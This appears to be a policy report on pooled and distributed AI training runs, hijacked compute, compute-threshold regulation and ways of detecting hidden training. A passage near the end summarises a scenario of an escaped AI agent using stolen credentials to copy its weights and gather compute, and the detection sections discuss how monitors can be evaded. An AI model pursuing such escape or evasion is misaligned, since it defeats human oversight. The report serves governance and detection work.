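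| Run | Date | Parameters | FLOP | Participants and hardware |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| INTELLECT-1 | 2024 | 10 billion | 6 × 10^22 | Up to 14 approved participants, 112 H100s |
| Consilience 40B | 2025 | 40 billion | 2.9 × 10^23 | Approved participants |
| Covenant-72B | 2025–26 | 72 billion | 4.8 × 10^23 | Up to 20 at a time, each expected to have eight or more B200s |
| Orion-100B | 2026 | 100 billion | 7 × 10^20 | One operator with 48 rented A100s |
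| Pluralis-8B | 2026 | 8.6 billion | 2.6 × 10^22 | 330 contributor machines, mostly consumer GPUs, plus the operator's own |

In April 2026, BlockEden.xyz's *Bittensor's SN3 Bets the Network on a Trillion-Parameter Training Run* described plans for a training run far larger than any of these. No results from a run of that size seem to have appeared, and Covenant-72B took only about a thousandth of the compute of Grok 4.

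Covenant-72B produced a usable model. It scored 67.1% on MMLU, a multiple-choice exam covering many subjects, against 65.6% for Meta's Llama 2 70B from 2023. Import AI's *ImportAI 449* (2026) compares it to a model that people would have been pleased to use in 2023 or 2024. Consilience scored only 24.2%, about what guessing among four answers would achieve, even though it used more than half as much compute as Covenant-72B. The training methods and data also differed, so little can be inferred about what a pooled model can do from the compute figure alone.

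The word "decentralised" can mislead readers about the hardware. Kryś and colleagues suggest reserving it for training on machines that a community contributes, without a central coordinator, and using "distributed" for one organisation's training across several sites. Orion-100B is distributed by this definition, since one operator had rented all 48 of its accelerators, which were in five American data centres. Covenant-72B is closer to decentralised, but Cruz puts the price of eight B200s at about $50 an hour and argues that almost nobody can afford to join. Cruz is promoting a rival system, but the price supports the argument, since 20 such participants would cost about $1,000 an hour.

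Hardware also determines what a chip registry would cover. Eight B200s equal about 18 H100-equivalents, so each Covenant-72B participant with that hardware would exceed the MIRI draft's limit of 16 on its own. INTELLECT-1's participants had eight H100s each and would individually fall below the limit, although the draft would count their machines as one cluster once they worked together. Pluralis-8B shows that people can train a real language model on consumer cards, which are harder to track, but only at a scale that two or three university servers could match.

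### Who developed the model, and who counts the FLOP?

Reporting duties fall on the developer, and in some pools the developer is fairly easy to identify. Covenant AI chose its model's design, data and training method, and published the result. Participants in the pool supplied the hardware and ran the software. A regulator could reasonably treat Covenant AI as the developer, much as it would a company that rents all its accelerators from a cloud provider.

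Teutonic-I is much harder to classify. It came from a competition on Bittensor, a blockchain network that rewards participants with its own digital token and also hosted Covenant-72B. According to dendriteholdings' *Teutonic-I 10B*, the model's public documentation, independent participants repeatedly trained the current best version further, and any new version that predicted text measurably better replaced it. The competition lasted 70 days and had 203 winners, and the organisers chose the 191st as the best.

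Each participant decided what data and hardware to use and how long to train. The published model may therefore contain the work of many people who never agreed on a common plan. The organisers set the architecture and the test, which might be enough to make them the developer, but they did not direct the training. The documentation does not identify the 12 datasets used in the competition's evaluations, and it reports no safety training.

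A rule based on training compute would also have to specify whether to count work that didn't go into the model. Anyone can estimate the compute that went into Covenant-72B from the number of parameters and tokens, without knowing who owned the chips. But Lidin and colleagues report that an average of 24.4 participants submitted updates at any time, and that the software used updates from an average of only 16.9. If the others each did the same amount of work, the pool performed about 6.9 × 10^23 FLOP, 44% more than went into the model.

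For Teutonic-I, the organisers would have to collect records from every participant whose version became part of the final model. They might also need records from nearly 2,000 unsuccessful challengers, if the rule counted discarded work. Nobody has published a total. The MIRI draft's definition of a cluster would not help much, because participants could train one after another on separate machines that never communicated.

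Agora gives the coordinator a better view, since its monitoring service records how much computation the pool has contributed. This record is enough for a voluntary report, but an authority checking the figure would have to rely on information from the contributors' own machines, because Pluralis has no direct access to them.

### What contributors know

Participants in Covenant-72B downloaded the training data and held a full copy of the model, so they could examine both. Contributors to Pluralis-8B each held only one stage of the model. A contributor looking only at their own machine would see streams of numbers, although Pluralis named the dataset and published the model's progress on a public dashboard.

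Pluralis regards this division as an advantage because, if nobody can copy the whole model, its value stays within the network and the people who supplied the hardware can share in it. *Unextractable Protocol Models* extends the idea to training and running a model without any participant holding all the weights. Contributors must then rely more on other people's descriptions of the model. In the Pluralis-8B run, the operator's machines saved copies of the stages, so the operator, unlike the contributors, could presumably have assembled the complete model.

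Installing a program is not enough for informed consent, because someone might be happy to help train a general language model but object to training a model for designing proteins. A coordinator could publish the purpose, data and planned size of a run before people join, and ask for their consent again if any of these changed.

### Recognising a hijacked machine

A coordinator also needs to know whether the person who offers a machine has the right to do so. Agora's admission service can check whether a machine is fast enough, runs the unmodified software, and can be reached by other machines. It also requires every machine to authenticate itself, so that the operator can identify and exclude one that misbehaves.

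None of these checks establishes who owns a server. If an intruder connected the Utrecht server to such a pool, it would be fast and reachable, and its credentials would prove only that the same account was still using it. The same problem arises if a university administrator contributes the server without permission.

Covenant AI's software checks whether each submitted update improves the model, whether the participant seems to have trained on the assigned data, and whether the participant may have copied someone else's work. These checks protect the model from bad contributions, but they don't help the coordinator detect stolen accelerators, which can produce equally good updates.

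Payment makes the problem more serious, because a pool that paid at least as well as cryptocurrency mining could give ordinary criminals a reason to train models even if they had no use for them.

Coordinators could reduce the risk by verifying participants' identities, as cloud companies would under a know-your-customer rule, and by asking the institution for confirmation when a machine is on a university or company network. They could also give owners a simple way to report misuse. Agora's operator already keeps a record of accounts and their machines, and can refuse to renew a machine's credentials. It could therefore remove the Utrecht server soon after the university complained, but the university would first have to notice the misuse.

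Stricter checks would conflict with the aim of letting anyone join. Covenant AI could give only a minimum count of participants in its run, because the blockchain identities it counted can pass from one person to another. A coordinator that does not know how many people took part can hardly confirm that each of them owned the hardware they used.

### Can anyone stop a run?

Someone could have stopped most of these runs. Orion-100B's operator ended its run after two days to save money. Pluralis ran the first and last stages of Pluralis-8B on its own cloud machines, along with the machines that averaged the updates, so training could not have continued without the company. Covenant-72B relied on software that selected the updates and on storage from Cloudflare, a large internet company. A government could have intervened through either.

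A dispute in April 2026 suggests that a blockchain does not necessarily remove central control. The Block's *'It is decentralization theatre'* (2026) reports that Covenant AI left Bittensor and accused Bittensor's co-founder, Jacob Steeves, of suspending token payments to Covenant AI's projects and withdrawing support for its infrastructure. Covenant AI's founder, Sam Dare, said that one man still controlled the network. Steeves responded publicly without addressing the accusations. If the accusations are true, one person could have put strong financial pressure on a training run without being able to switch off the participants' machines.

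Kryś and colleagues are more worried about a future system with no coordinator, in which the machines find one another, check each other's work and replace any that fail. Governments would have no one to order to stop the run, and shutting down a few machines would not end it. No training project had fully achieved this when they wrote in 2025, but some companies had made it an explicit goal.

Kryś and colleagues describe three further risks. Pooled training could spread advanced capabilities to more people, especially if companies stop releasing the weights of their best models. Developers could divide a run between several cloud providers to keep each part below a reporting threshold, which providers would struggle to notice unless they shared information. Scattered training is also harder to detect in general. But they expect the largest companies to stay ahead, because those companies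 can use the same methods with far more compute. Export controls on chips would therefore remain useful.

Alexander Long of Pluralis, one of the people behind Agora, argues in *Protocol Learning, Decentralized Frontier Risk and the No-Off Problem* (2024) that open training networks would reduce the overall risk from the most advanced models compared with development by a few companies. Long's reasons are that the networks' work would be more transparent, control would be shared, and more people would have access to the results. *Democratizing LLM Training with the Edge* (2026) makes the related complaint that only the largest technology firms can afford to pretrain leading models and that public academic research lags well behind.

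The evidence for Long's view is mixed so far. Covenant AI and Pluralis have published far more about how they trained their models than most leading companies do. The organisers of Teutonic-I held an open competition, but outsiders cannot find out what data went into the model, so open participation does not guarantee transparency about training. The Bittensor dispute also raises doubts about how widely control is shared.

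Long also concedes that once many people train and run a model together, no single party may be able to stop it, which the title calls the no-off problem. Kryś and colleagues note that the field has recognised this problem without finding a clear solution. A model divided into stages would stop working if every machine holding a particular stage left. But the contributors would have to agree to leave, and a network that pays them gives them a reason to stay. The owners of any hijacked machines could not take part in that decision unless they discovered that their hardware was in the pool.

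## Estimates of the training that hijacked machines could support

In theory, 100,000 hijacked home computers could do about 2.6 × 10^24 FLOP of training in 100 days, a quarter of the EU's threshold. They would achieve much less in practice, because home computers are badly suited to training and their owners would disrupt the work. A thousand hijacked H100s would be faster than all 100,000 home computers. Public records show no training run of either kind, so these figures describe what the hardware could do, not what anyone is likely to try.

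### A simple upper bound

The calculation is the same as for a company's cluster, with one more factor, because an intruder can use a hijacked machine only when it is switched on, online and free:

training compute = machines × peak speed × utilisation × share of time available × duration

The result is an upper bound in that it treats every operation as useful training. It does not subtract the work repeated when a machine disappears, or the learning lost when copies of the model rarely exchange updates.

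Suppose each home computer has a graphics card with a peak speed of 50 TFLOP/s, the training software achieves 20% of that, and the machine is available 30% of the time. It then averages 3 TFLOP/s over the whole day. A hundred thousand such machines would average 3 × 10^17 FLOP/s, or about 2.6 × 10^24 FLOP over 100 days (8.64 million seconds).

| Hijacked capacity | Duration | FLOP | A job of similar size |
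|---|---|---|---|
| 100,000 home computers | 100 days | 2.6 × 10^24 | Pretraining of DeepSeek-V3 (3 × 10^24) |
| 3,400 home computers | 100 days | 8.8 × 10^22 | INTELLECT-1 (6 × 10^22) |
| 1,000 H100s at 40% utilisation | 10 days | 3.4 × 10^23 | Fine-tuning of Llama 3.1 405B (3.5 × 10^23) |
| The Utrecht server's 8 H100s at 40% utilisation | 100 days | 2.7 × 10^22 | Pluralis-8B (2.6 × 10^22) |

The figure of 3,400 is the published count of servers in the PoeLLM botnet. Their hardware is unknown, so the second row is not an estimate of what the botnet's operator could do.

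DeepSeek-V3 is a useful comparison for the largest case, the 100,000 home computers. *The Feasibility of Training Sovereign Language Models in the Global South* (2025) uses DeepSeek-V3's training compute as the benchmark for a national model good enough for education, legal reasoning and public administration, though not at the frontier. The home computers would pass the MIRI draft's limit of 10^24 FLOP in 39 days. They would need just over a year to reach the EU's 10^25 and more than ten years to reach California's 10^26.

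### How realistic are the assumptions?

Nobody seems to have measured the average speed of the home computers that intruders can take over, so 50 TFLOP/s is a guess. Folding@home offers a rough check. If its peak speed had come entirely from its 280,000 GPUs, each would have delivered about 8.7 TFLOP/s, close to the 10 TFLOP/s that the example assumes while a machine is running. But if the total is divided among all five million or so processors and GPUs in the project, the average is only 0.5 TFLOP/s. A botnet that took over computers at random would include many office laptops, so its average might be nearer the lower figure. (The comparison is loose, since the work was different and the hardware dates from 2020 or earlier.)

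The evidence on utilisation is better. Avraham and colleagues report that Pluralis-8B processed 4.2 tokens for every trillion operations its pooled hardware could have done at peak speed. At six operations per parameter per token, utilisation was about 22%. The same calculation gives about 34% for their comparison run on H100s in one place. The 20% assumed for hijacked home computers is therefore almost as high as a specialist team achieved with purpose-built software and willing contributors.

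The 40% utilisation for hijacked H100s is also rather high. *Apertus* (2025) describes an open model with 70 billion parameters, trained on a Swiss supercomputer with 6.74 × 10^24 FLOP. Its developers estimate that the run would take about 90 days on 4,096 GPUs, including overheads. These chips have the same peak speed as an H100, so the utilisation would be about 21%. At that rate, 1,000 hijacked H100s would do 1.8 × 10^23 FLOP in ten days, about half the figure in the table.

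The assumed availability of 30%, or about seven hours a day, also has no source. Errors in these assumptions compound because the formula multiplies them together. With an average peak of 10 TFLOP/s, 10% utilisation and 10% availability, the 100,000 computers would perform 9 × 10^22 FLOP. With 150 TFLOP/s, 25% utilisation and 60% availability, they would perform 1.9 × 10^25, almost twice the EU threshold. Both sets of values are conceivable, and the results differ by a factor of more than 200.

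### Why home computers would fall short

Memory limits which machines can take part. Pluralis divided its 8.6-billion-parameter model into seven stages, so each contributor's machine held about 1.2 billion parameters. If developers split DeepSeek-V3's 671 billion parameters into pieces of that size, a single copy would need about 550 machines, and each piece of text would have to pass through them in sequence and back. For these reasons, a botnet that could perform enough operations to train a model like DeepSeek-V3 could still be unable to train one.

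Home internet connections are also slow, particularly for sending data. Epoch AI puts a typical upload speed at 60 megabits per second, and Rahman cites averages of 57 in the United States and 47 in China. If home computers had to complete each exchange of full updates within ten minutes over such links, they could train a model of at most about 600 million parameters. Methods such as DiLoCo greatly relax this limit, but the regular uploads would still compete for bandwidth with the household's other traffic, such as video calls.

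Mixed hardware also makes training harder. *Democratizing LLM Training with the Edge* points out that if every machine gets the same amount of work, the fast ones wait for the slow ones. Different generations of chips support different number formats, and combining their results can introduce errors that nobody notices until the training goes wrong. Software written for a recent version of Nvidia's programming tools may also fail on an older one. Upgrades are slow to arrange even among universities that want to cooperate, and an intruder can't ask the owners of 100,000 hijacked machines to update their drivers. The largest model in the paper's experiments had only about a billion parameters.

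In Avraham and colleagues' tests on a one-billion-parameter model, training still worked when machines differed in speed by a factor of ten. Training got worse when fewer than about 85% of the machines finished averaging their parameters, but recovered once the software removed the failing ones.

Machines would join and leave a training run on a botnet far more often than they did with Pluralis-8B, which had 669 arrivals and 607 departures in 40 days, or about 32 changes a day. If 100,000 owners each switched their computer on and off once a day, there would be 200,000 changes a day, or more than two every second. Each returning machine would need a recent copy of its part of the model before it could contribute anything useful.

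Spreading the work across many machines also makes each operation less productive. Epoch AI found a trend in which an eightfold increase in participants reduces effective compute by a third. For the 30,000 home computers online at any moment, that trend would give a reduction by a factor of about 7.5, so the 2.6 × 10^24 FLOP would be equivalent to about 3.5 × 10^23 FLOP in a single data centre. The trend is untested at that scale, and the reduction would probably be smaller if groups of machines shared each copy of the model, because there would be fewer copies to drift apart.

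All of these difficulties except the scale affect volunteers' machines too. A hijacked computer differs from a contributed one in how its owner reacts. A volunteer expects the fan to run and the room to get warmer, whereas a victim may wonder why the computer is loud, hot and slow. A graphics card that draws 300 watts for seven hours a day adds about 65 kilowatt-hours a month to the electricity bill. No study seems to have measured how soon people notice, but a job that uses less of the machine attracts less attention and does less training.

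Antivirus software can also remove the intruder's program from thousands of computers once a security company has identified it on one. Volunteer projects don't face this threat, but botnets do, and 100 days is a long time for a botnet of constantly busy machines to remain intact.

### Data-centre accelerators are the richer target

At 40% utilisation, an H100 running around the clock does the work of 130 of the home computers in the example. The eight in the Utrecht basement match about 1,050. Each H100 has 80 gigabytes of memory, more than three times as much as a leading gaming card, and a cluster's accelerators are usually identical, always on and joined by fast links. Anyone training a model on stolen capacity would therefore gain much more from one professional cluster than from malware on tens of thousands of home computers.

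This is fairly good news for compute monitoring, because the exemption for home computers covers a very large share of machines but a much smaller share of the useful training they could support. The capacity most worth stealing is largely in places that a registry would list, so the authorities would at least know which operators' security matters.

Any monitoring scheme should therefore include security at monitored sites. It could require the owner of a registered cluster to compare the hours its accelerators worked with the hours of approved jobs, investigate any difference, and restrict who can start large jobs. The readings would have to come from a source that an intruder in the cluster could not alter, since the owner's dashboard in the ShadowRay campaign showed busy GPUs as idle. These requirements would be modest for a company that already bills its customers by the hour, but harder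 to meet for a university department whose server has no full-time administrator.

Stealing ten days of computing time on 1,000 H100s would be conspicuous in many clusters. The time would be worth $720,000 at $3 per GPU-hour. The theft would occupy 6% of the cluster on which Meta trained Llama 3.1 405B, and would delay other jobs if that cluster were fully booked. Idle accelerators are more exposed because no one is waiting to use them.

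The published cases are also much smaller. The largest hijacked cluster was at most about as fast as 50 H100s. At that speed, ten days of training would come to 1.7 × 10^22 FLOP, a twentieth of the amount in the table.

### Epoch AI's projection

In December 2025, Epoch AI examined how far training over the internet could grow when hardware owners take part willingly. The compute used in the largest such runs had grown about 600,000-fold since 2020, or 20-fold a year, while the compute used in frontier training runs was growing fivefold a year. If both trends continued, internet training would catch up in about five and a half years.

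Epoch AI does not expect this to happen, because somebody has to supply the hardware. It used three comparisons to judge how much a network might attract:

- The world had about 15.7 million H100-equivalents of AI chips, and the largest data centres held about 300,000 each, less than 2% of the total. Many of the other chips may stand idle for long periods, but a pooled project could reach only an unknown fraction of them.
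- Folding@home's peak speed, kept up for 100 days, would give about 2 × 10^25 FLOP, similar to the training of GPT-4.
- Bitcoin's miners had built about $30 billion of equipment. The same money would buy an AI data centre of about a gigawatt, enough for a run of about 3 × 10^27 FLOP.

Using Folding@home and Bitcoin as reference points, Epoch AI concludes that the largest networks could grow by a factor of 30 to 3,000. If training runs also lasted longer, they could use 50 to 5,000 times more compute than the largest internet runs so far. Epoch AI estimates that the rapid growth could last another three to six years. (At a growth rate of 20-fold a year, however, even a 5,000-fold increase would take less than three years.) The networks would still be unlikely to catch up with the frontier this decade.

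Slow connections are not the main obstacle in this analysis. INTELLECT-1 used only two fairly basic ways to save bandwidth, and stronger compression could in theory have allowed a model eight times larger, trained with about 64 times the compute. But many of the techniques have not been combined or tried at scale, and each reduces quality somewhat.

Public runs have since fallen behind the trend. Another 20-fold increase would have put the record at around 10^25 FLOP by the end of 2026, but the largest known run is still Covenant-72B, which used less than a twentieth of that. One slow year doesn't refute a five-year trend, but it is consistent with Epoch AI's view that hardware would be the limit.

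Little of the projected growth would be available to an intruder. People bought and ran Bitcoin equipment because they were paid to, and a hijacker would not pay them. Folding@home is a closer comparison, but its volunteers installed the software themselves and left it running. The idle chips matter more, because a thousand H100s are about one in 16,000 of Epoch AI's total, and an intruder would need only a tiny share of the world's accelerators to be badly guarded.

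### Do compute thresholds still work?

Commentators have drawn opposite conclusions from the progress in scattered training. Transformer's *Decentralized training isn't a policy nightmare* (2025) finds that it changes little for the largest pretraining runs. The compute researchers Lennart Heim and Konstantin Pilz told Transformer that only about a dozen companies own enough data-centre capacity for a frontier model, even if they spread the work over many sites. A government can track the chip purchases of that few companies, and cloud providers could share information about their largest customers. Ege Erdil, then at Epoch AI, considered frontier training on ordinary computers almost impossible because the internet is too slow and unreliable.

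Dean Ball, a writer on AI policy, argued in *Decentralized Training and the Fall of Compute Thresholds* (Hyperdimensional, late 2024) that scattered training could defeat rules based on compute. A know-your-customer rule that applies only above a certain size would not cover a run whose parts each fall below it. Ball did not base his argument on botnets, and he thought it unlikely that training would come to resemble Folding@home. He also acknowledged that nobody then knew whether training could span data centres with different owners or different kinds of chips.

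Later training runs have mostly supported Ball on the technical questions. Covenant-72B combined hardware from many owners, and Pluralis-8B combined many kinds of graphics card. Transformer predicted that scattered sites would need large amounts of new fibre-optic cable, which would be easy to spot, but both runs used existing internet connections. Transformer has been right about scale so far, since the public runs remain far smaller than frontier runs.

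Part of the disagreement comes from using one term for the two kinds of training that Kryś and colleagues distinguish. Transformer's reassurance is strongest for large companies that link their own data centres, which are few and visible. It is weaker for communities and weakest for intruders.

Theft weakens the argument from concentrated ownership, because the people using the chips may not be their owners. A thief could find enough chips for a frontier model at any of the dozen companies that have that many. Ball's argument about thresholds applies to hijacked machines without any deliberate splitting, since they are already separate and small. But even on generous assumptions, the 100,000 home computers would do only a quarter of the EU threshold's FLOP in 100 days. Stolen capacity therefore threatens a rule set at 10^22 or 10^24 FLOP, such as the MIRI draft, much sooner than one set at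 10^25 or 10^26.

That conclusion will become outdated, because a fixed amount of compute can train a better model each year. In *Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities*, Pilz, Heim and Brown call this trend increasing compute efficiency. Ball notes that models with 8 billion parameters matched the original GPT-4 on important tests 18 months after GPT-4's release.

Rahman uses an estimate that training methods become three times as efficient each year. If that continued for three years, 2.6 × 10^24 FLOP would achieve what takes 7 × 10^25 today, about the estimated training compute of GPT-5. The leading developers would have advanced too, so a hijacker would still be behind them. That lag would do little to reassure a government worried about a particular dangerous ability, because the ability would be just as dangerous in a model that was no longer the best.

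### Fine-tuning and inference need far less

A thief can skip most of this computation by starting from a trained model. Fine-tuning a 70-billion-parameter model on a billion tokens takes about 4.2 × 10^20 FLOP by the usual rule of thumb. The Utrecht server could do it in about a day and a half.

Fine-tuning can also be much lighter on memory and connections. *Democratizing LLM Training with the Edge* mentions a common method called LoRA, short for low-rank adaptation, which leaves the original parameters alone and trains a small addition to them. Many of a model's parameters form square tables of numbers. For a table with d rows and d columns, LoRA trains one table of d × r numbers and another of r × d, and adds their product to the original:

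parameters trained = 2 × d × r instead of d²

If d is 8,192 and r is 16, this is about 262,000 numbers instead of 67 million, a 256-fold reduction. Machines that share the work exchange correspondingly less data. Each machine still has to hold and run the full model, so LoRA does not make a large model fit on a small computer.

Using a model takes even less compute. In *Small models, big threats*, RAND researcher Puri (2026) estimated the compute needed for four kinds of harmful campaign, each with a real precedent: fraudulent emails to a company's staff, political disinformation, voice-cloning fraud and fake nude images. Puri divided each campaign into pieces of text, sound or images, measured the compute needed to produce them on a V100, and varied the size of the models and of the campaign. The estimates were then widened tenfold in both directions to allow for unknown tasks and savings.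 Ten V100s would provide more compute than even the upper estimates for all four.

The estimate for the disinformation campaign is the easiest to check by hand. The campaign's precedent was a network of 13,000 automated Twitter accounts that posted about 65,000 messages around the Brexit referendum. At the top of Puri's range, a 30-billion-parameter model generates 100,000 messages of 100 tokens each. This takes about 6 × 10^17 FLOP, which is about 17 million times smaller than the EU's threshold for training. An H100 at 40% utilisation would need 25 minutes, but utilisation is usually lower for generating text than for training, so a few hours may be more realistic.

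A compute threshold low enough to cover the disinformation campaign would not be useful, because it would also cover ordinary biology. Puri estimates that predicting the shapes of 559 proteins with AlphaFold takes 10^17 to 10^18 FLOP.

Puri's estimates assume that models with fewer than 30 billion parameters are good enough for the campaigns, though Puri accepts that this is not fully proven. The study cites an experiment in which models with as few as 7 billion parameters were more politically persuasive than a human control group. The study also finds that the model size needed for a given score on a set of standard tests fell about tenfold in a year, though developers may have tuned some models to do well on those tests. The campaigns use models that are already trained, so the results do not show that anyone could train a dangerous new model on stolen hardware.

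They also do not show that theft is necessary. Ten second-hand V100s cost only thousands of dollars, according to Puri, so a criminal could buy them instead. Stealing access saves that money, makes the user harder to identify and, in the case of LLMjacking, can provide a much better model than the criminal could run at home. Preventing theft would make such campaigns somewhat harder but would not stop them. Stolen capacity is already enough for this kind of harm, while a large pretraining run on hijacked machines is still hypothetical.

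An AI system that escaped its developer's control would also need computing capacity mainly for inference. In *Signals in the Noise*, Bollinger, Aboserie and colleagues (2026) describe a scenario in which an agent uses stolen credentials to copy its weights to outside cloud servers, then acquires more capacity to run further copies. They wrote in June 2026 that existing systems had not fully demonstrated the necessary abilities, but they cite tests in which models had completed parts of the process, such as starting cloud servers and copying weights out of weakly protected systems.

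Bollinger and colleagues do not estimate how much capacity such a system might obtain, but memory requirements give some idea of what it could do with a given amount. If the weights took up 400 gigabytes, an eight-H100 server could hold one copy, and 1,000 hijacked H100s could hold 125. Each copy could work on many tasks at once. A home computer with a 24-gigabyte card could not hold a single copy, so professional clusters are the more useful targets here too.

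An escaped agent might not need to copy its weights. Bollinger and colleagues point out that it could instead send its requests to commercial AI providers, and they consider traffic to this small group of companies the most reliable place to look for such an agent. If the agent used someone else's access keys, this would be LLMjacking by an agent rather than a person, and the victim's bill might again be the first sign of it.

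## Experiments in detecting unreported training

In tests, researchers could tell from a chip's own sensors whether it was training a model, with about 98% accuracy. Simulations suggest that a power meter at a data centre could reveal large training runs, and electricity-grid data could help inspectors find undeclared sites. These methods are mainly useful against developers who hide a training run on their own hardware. They are much less useful against intruders, because a sensor or meter can't show whether the owner approved the job.

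### Sensor readings from the chip

Nvidia's GPUs constantly measure their own power draw, temperature, clock speeds, memory use and data traffic. *Detecting Hidden ML Training With Zero-Overhead Telemetry* (Rahman and Tajdari, 2026) tests whether nine such readings, taken once a second, are enough to recognise training. Collecting them does not measurably slow the chip, and the readings contain nothing from the model's weights or training data.

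Rahman and Tajdari carried out 1,404 runs on nine GPU models, from a gaming laptop's card to the B200. They trained models in 867 runs, used finished models in 352, and did unrelated work, such as scientific simulation, video rendering and cryptocurrency mining, in the other 185. They then built a random forest, a program that combines the votes of many decision trees (here 400), and tested it on 30-second stretches of readings from runs it had not seen.

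The classifier was right 98.2% of the time. It recognised 98.9% of the training and wrongly flagged 3.1% of everything else. It was also at least 99.4% accurate on GPU models that were missing from its own training data. The main physical reason it can distinguish training from inference is that training takes about three times as much computation per token, and correspondingly more energy.

Rahman and Tajdari disguised 421 of the training runs as other kinds of work. The classifier's accuracy averaged about 95% on kinds of disguise that were new to it. In the hardest tests, in which the evader had studied the classifier, accuracy was between 43% and 87%. But the classifier recognised at least 99.6% of the disguised training that used several GPUs, which matters more because large models need many GPUs.

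A false-alarm rate of 3.1% is still high for a cloud company. If a provider checked 10,000 ordinary inference jobs and one thief's training job once each, it would probably flag the thief's job and about 300 of the ordinary ones. The provider could set a stricter threshold to reduce false alarms, but it might then miss some training.

The method also depends on readings that have not been falsified. A cloud customer normally controls only their own software, so a thief with a stolen account could not easily alter the provider's measurements. An intruder who controls a whole server may be able to alter them, as the misleading dashboard in the ShadowRay campaign suggests. Rahman and Tajdari conclude that a dependable system would need tamper-resistant sensors, digitally signed readings and protected monitoring software.

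This method is therefore best suited to detecting unauthorised use of stolen cloud accounts, especially if the victim normally only runs finished models. A training job on such an account would be unusual, and the provider could ask the customer about it. On the university's server in Utrecht, where researchers train their own models every week, the classifier would correctly report training whether the job belonged to a doctoral student or an intruder. The same is true of an employee's private job. A stolen chip would still produce the readings, but its new holder would have no reason to send them to anyone.

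### Monitoring by cloud providers

Cloud providers could also use records from whole clusters. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* cites classifiers that used power consumption, network traffic, and chip and memory activity to identify AI training with 95% accuracy across ten types of model. Accuracy fell when training was spread over several providers, because each provider sees only its own part.

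*Detecting Compute Structuring in AI Governance Is Likely Feasible* (Seferis and Fist, 2025) examines customers who split or alter their jobs to avoid a rule, and concludes that providers could probably detect this. The proposal assumes that providers can estimate each job's operations, memory and network traffic, verify their customers' identities, and report large training jobs in anonymised form to a central body, which could then look for related jobs at different companies.

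Their conclusion comes from analyzing scenarios, so it is weaker evidence than a test on real customers' jobs would be. Theft also undermines one of the analysis's assumptions, because the identity on a stolen account is the victim's. The technical records of the thief's job would still be accurate, and could help investigators connect several thefts once one victim had complained.

*Verifying International Agreements on AI*, a 2025 study mostly by RAND researchers, distinguishes undeclared use of declared clusters from hidden data centres. A hijacked server in a known facility and a stolen cloud account both fall into the first category, although the study is about governments that might break an agreement, not thieves. It proposes six layers of verification, including monitoring built into chips, whistleblower programmes and conventional intelligence work. Having several layers is useful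 against theft too, since a whistleblower may know who started a job even if the chip's sensors can only show what kind of job it is.

### A data centre's power draw

*Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power* (Kimpson, Baker and Graham, 2026) describes a method that does not rely on the operator's chips or staff. An outside verifier would install a tamper-evident power meter on the data centre's electricity supply and look for the regular rise and fall in power use that training causes. Chips that train a model together all draw high power while they calculate, then less while they exchange corrections, in a cycle that repeats about once a second. Inference has no such steady cycle because the mix of users' requests keeps changing.

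The rhythm drifts during a real run, for instance when a chip overheats and the others have to wait for it. Kimpson and colleagues therefore borrowed a technique called Viterbi tracking from sonar and the search for gravitational waves. Their software cuts a five-minute recording into overlapping 16-second frames and measures how strongly the power varies at each frequency in each frame. It then looks for the best path from frame to frame:

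score = (total strength along the path − total change in frequency) / number of frames

The strength is the logarithm of the power at that frequency divided by the typical power in the same frame. The software counts changes in frequency in steps of 0.0625 cycles per second. A steady or slowly drifting rhythm gets a high score, while random peaks lose points for each jump between unrelated frequencies. The software reports training if the score is above a level that only 1% of recordings without training reach.

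In simulations, the tracker found at least 96% of undisguised training runs. A simpler test for a single fixed frequency found 98% of them when the rhythm was steady, but only 23% when it drifted moderately. The tracker needs a meter that takes at least two readings a second and averages each over no more than half a second. With one-second averages, it found only about a third of the runs.

A data centre produces 288 five-minute recordings a day, so a 1% false-alarm rate would mean about three false alarms a day. Kimpson and colleagues reduced the number by combining evidence from successive recordings, and had three false alarms in 2,000 simulated days without hidden training. Even against the most effective disguise they tried, the combined test caught 87% of hidden training runs within a day. In a small experiment, a model trained with that disguise needed 93% more compute to reach the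 same quality.

These results are promising, but the recordings came from a simulated data centre. The training part of the simulation uses published measurements, whereas Kimpson and colleagues had to build the inference part themselves and have not checked it against a real facility. The tracker also detects a rhythm that is not always a sign of training, since large batches of inference and the chip's own power management can produce a similar one.

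The simulated hidden run usually had a 90% share of the data centre's peak AI power. The tracker still found every run when the share was only 20%, so it might detect an intruder who took over a large part of a cluster that was supposed to run only inference. But the simulation included four small training jobs in its normal background, each with a share of about 1.25%, and a hijack of a few servers in a large facility would probably look like one of these. If the facility also trains models legitimately, the tracker will find those runs too, without showing which runs the owner had approved.

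### Searching the electricity grid

A meter at a data centre is useful only if the authorities know where the data centre is. *Detection of dark compute via grid-side power monitoring*, by Dan Parshall, examines whether monitoring the American electricity grid could reveal undeclared sites. The smallest site in the study has 16 H100s, the most that an owner could leave unregistered under the MIRI draft treaty.

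An H100 and its share of the server draw about 1 kilowatt during training, so the site's servers draw about 16 kilowatts. Cooling adds about 60%, bringing the total to roughly 26 kilowatts. An average American household uses 1.2 kilowatts, so the site uses as much electricity as about 20 households. Parshall considers a site of this size in a private home very unlikely, since it would probably also need a second air conditioner running all year.

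A site with its own commercial meter would be easier to confuse with a legitimate business. About 943,000 of the 5.9 million commercial buildings in the United States use more than 25 kilowatts on average. But most businesses use much less electricity at night, unlike a training site, which runs around the clock. In a sample of 796 buildings that averaged at least 50 kilowatts, only six had nearly constant consumption in a typical month. If that proportion held for all 943,000, inspectors would have about 7,000 innocent buildings to rule out. This estimate is rough because the sample consists mainly of university and public buildings.

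Koopmanschap and Barten are less optimistic than Parshall. They find that even 100 H100-equivalents, which draw about 100 kilowatts, have no distinctive external power signature, because at least 10,000 data centres worldwide use that much. The two studies are compatible because they assume access to different information. Koopmanschap and Barten mainly consider the size of a load and note that power monitoring needs the utility's cooperation. Parshall assumes that a government can trust its own country's meter readings and examine how consumption changes through the day.

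Sites that share a meter with a larger business are harder to find. Parshall assumes that grid data would expose any site using more than a fifth of its host's electricity, which leaves about 235,000 premises that could contain a 16-chip site. Parshall then calculates how many random inspections of these premises it would take to find at least one site of a hidden network within two years.

Suppose the network has S sites among N possible premises, and inspectors visit k different premises in the two years. Each site avoids a visit with probability 1 − k/N, so the chance that all of them do is about (1 − k/N)^S. To find at least one with probability p, inspectors need this many visits a year:

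k / 2 = N × [1 − (1 − p)^(1/S)] / 2

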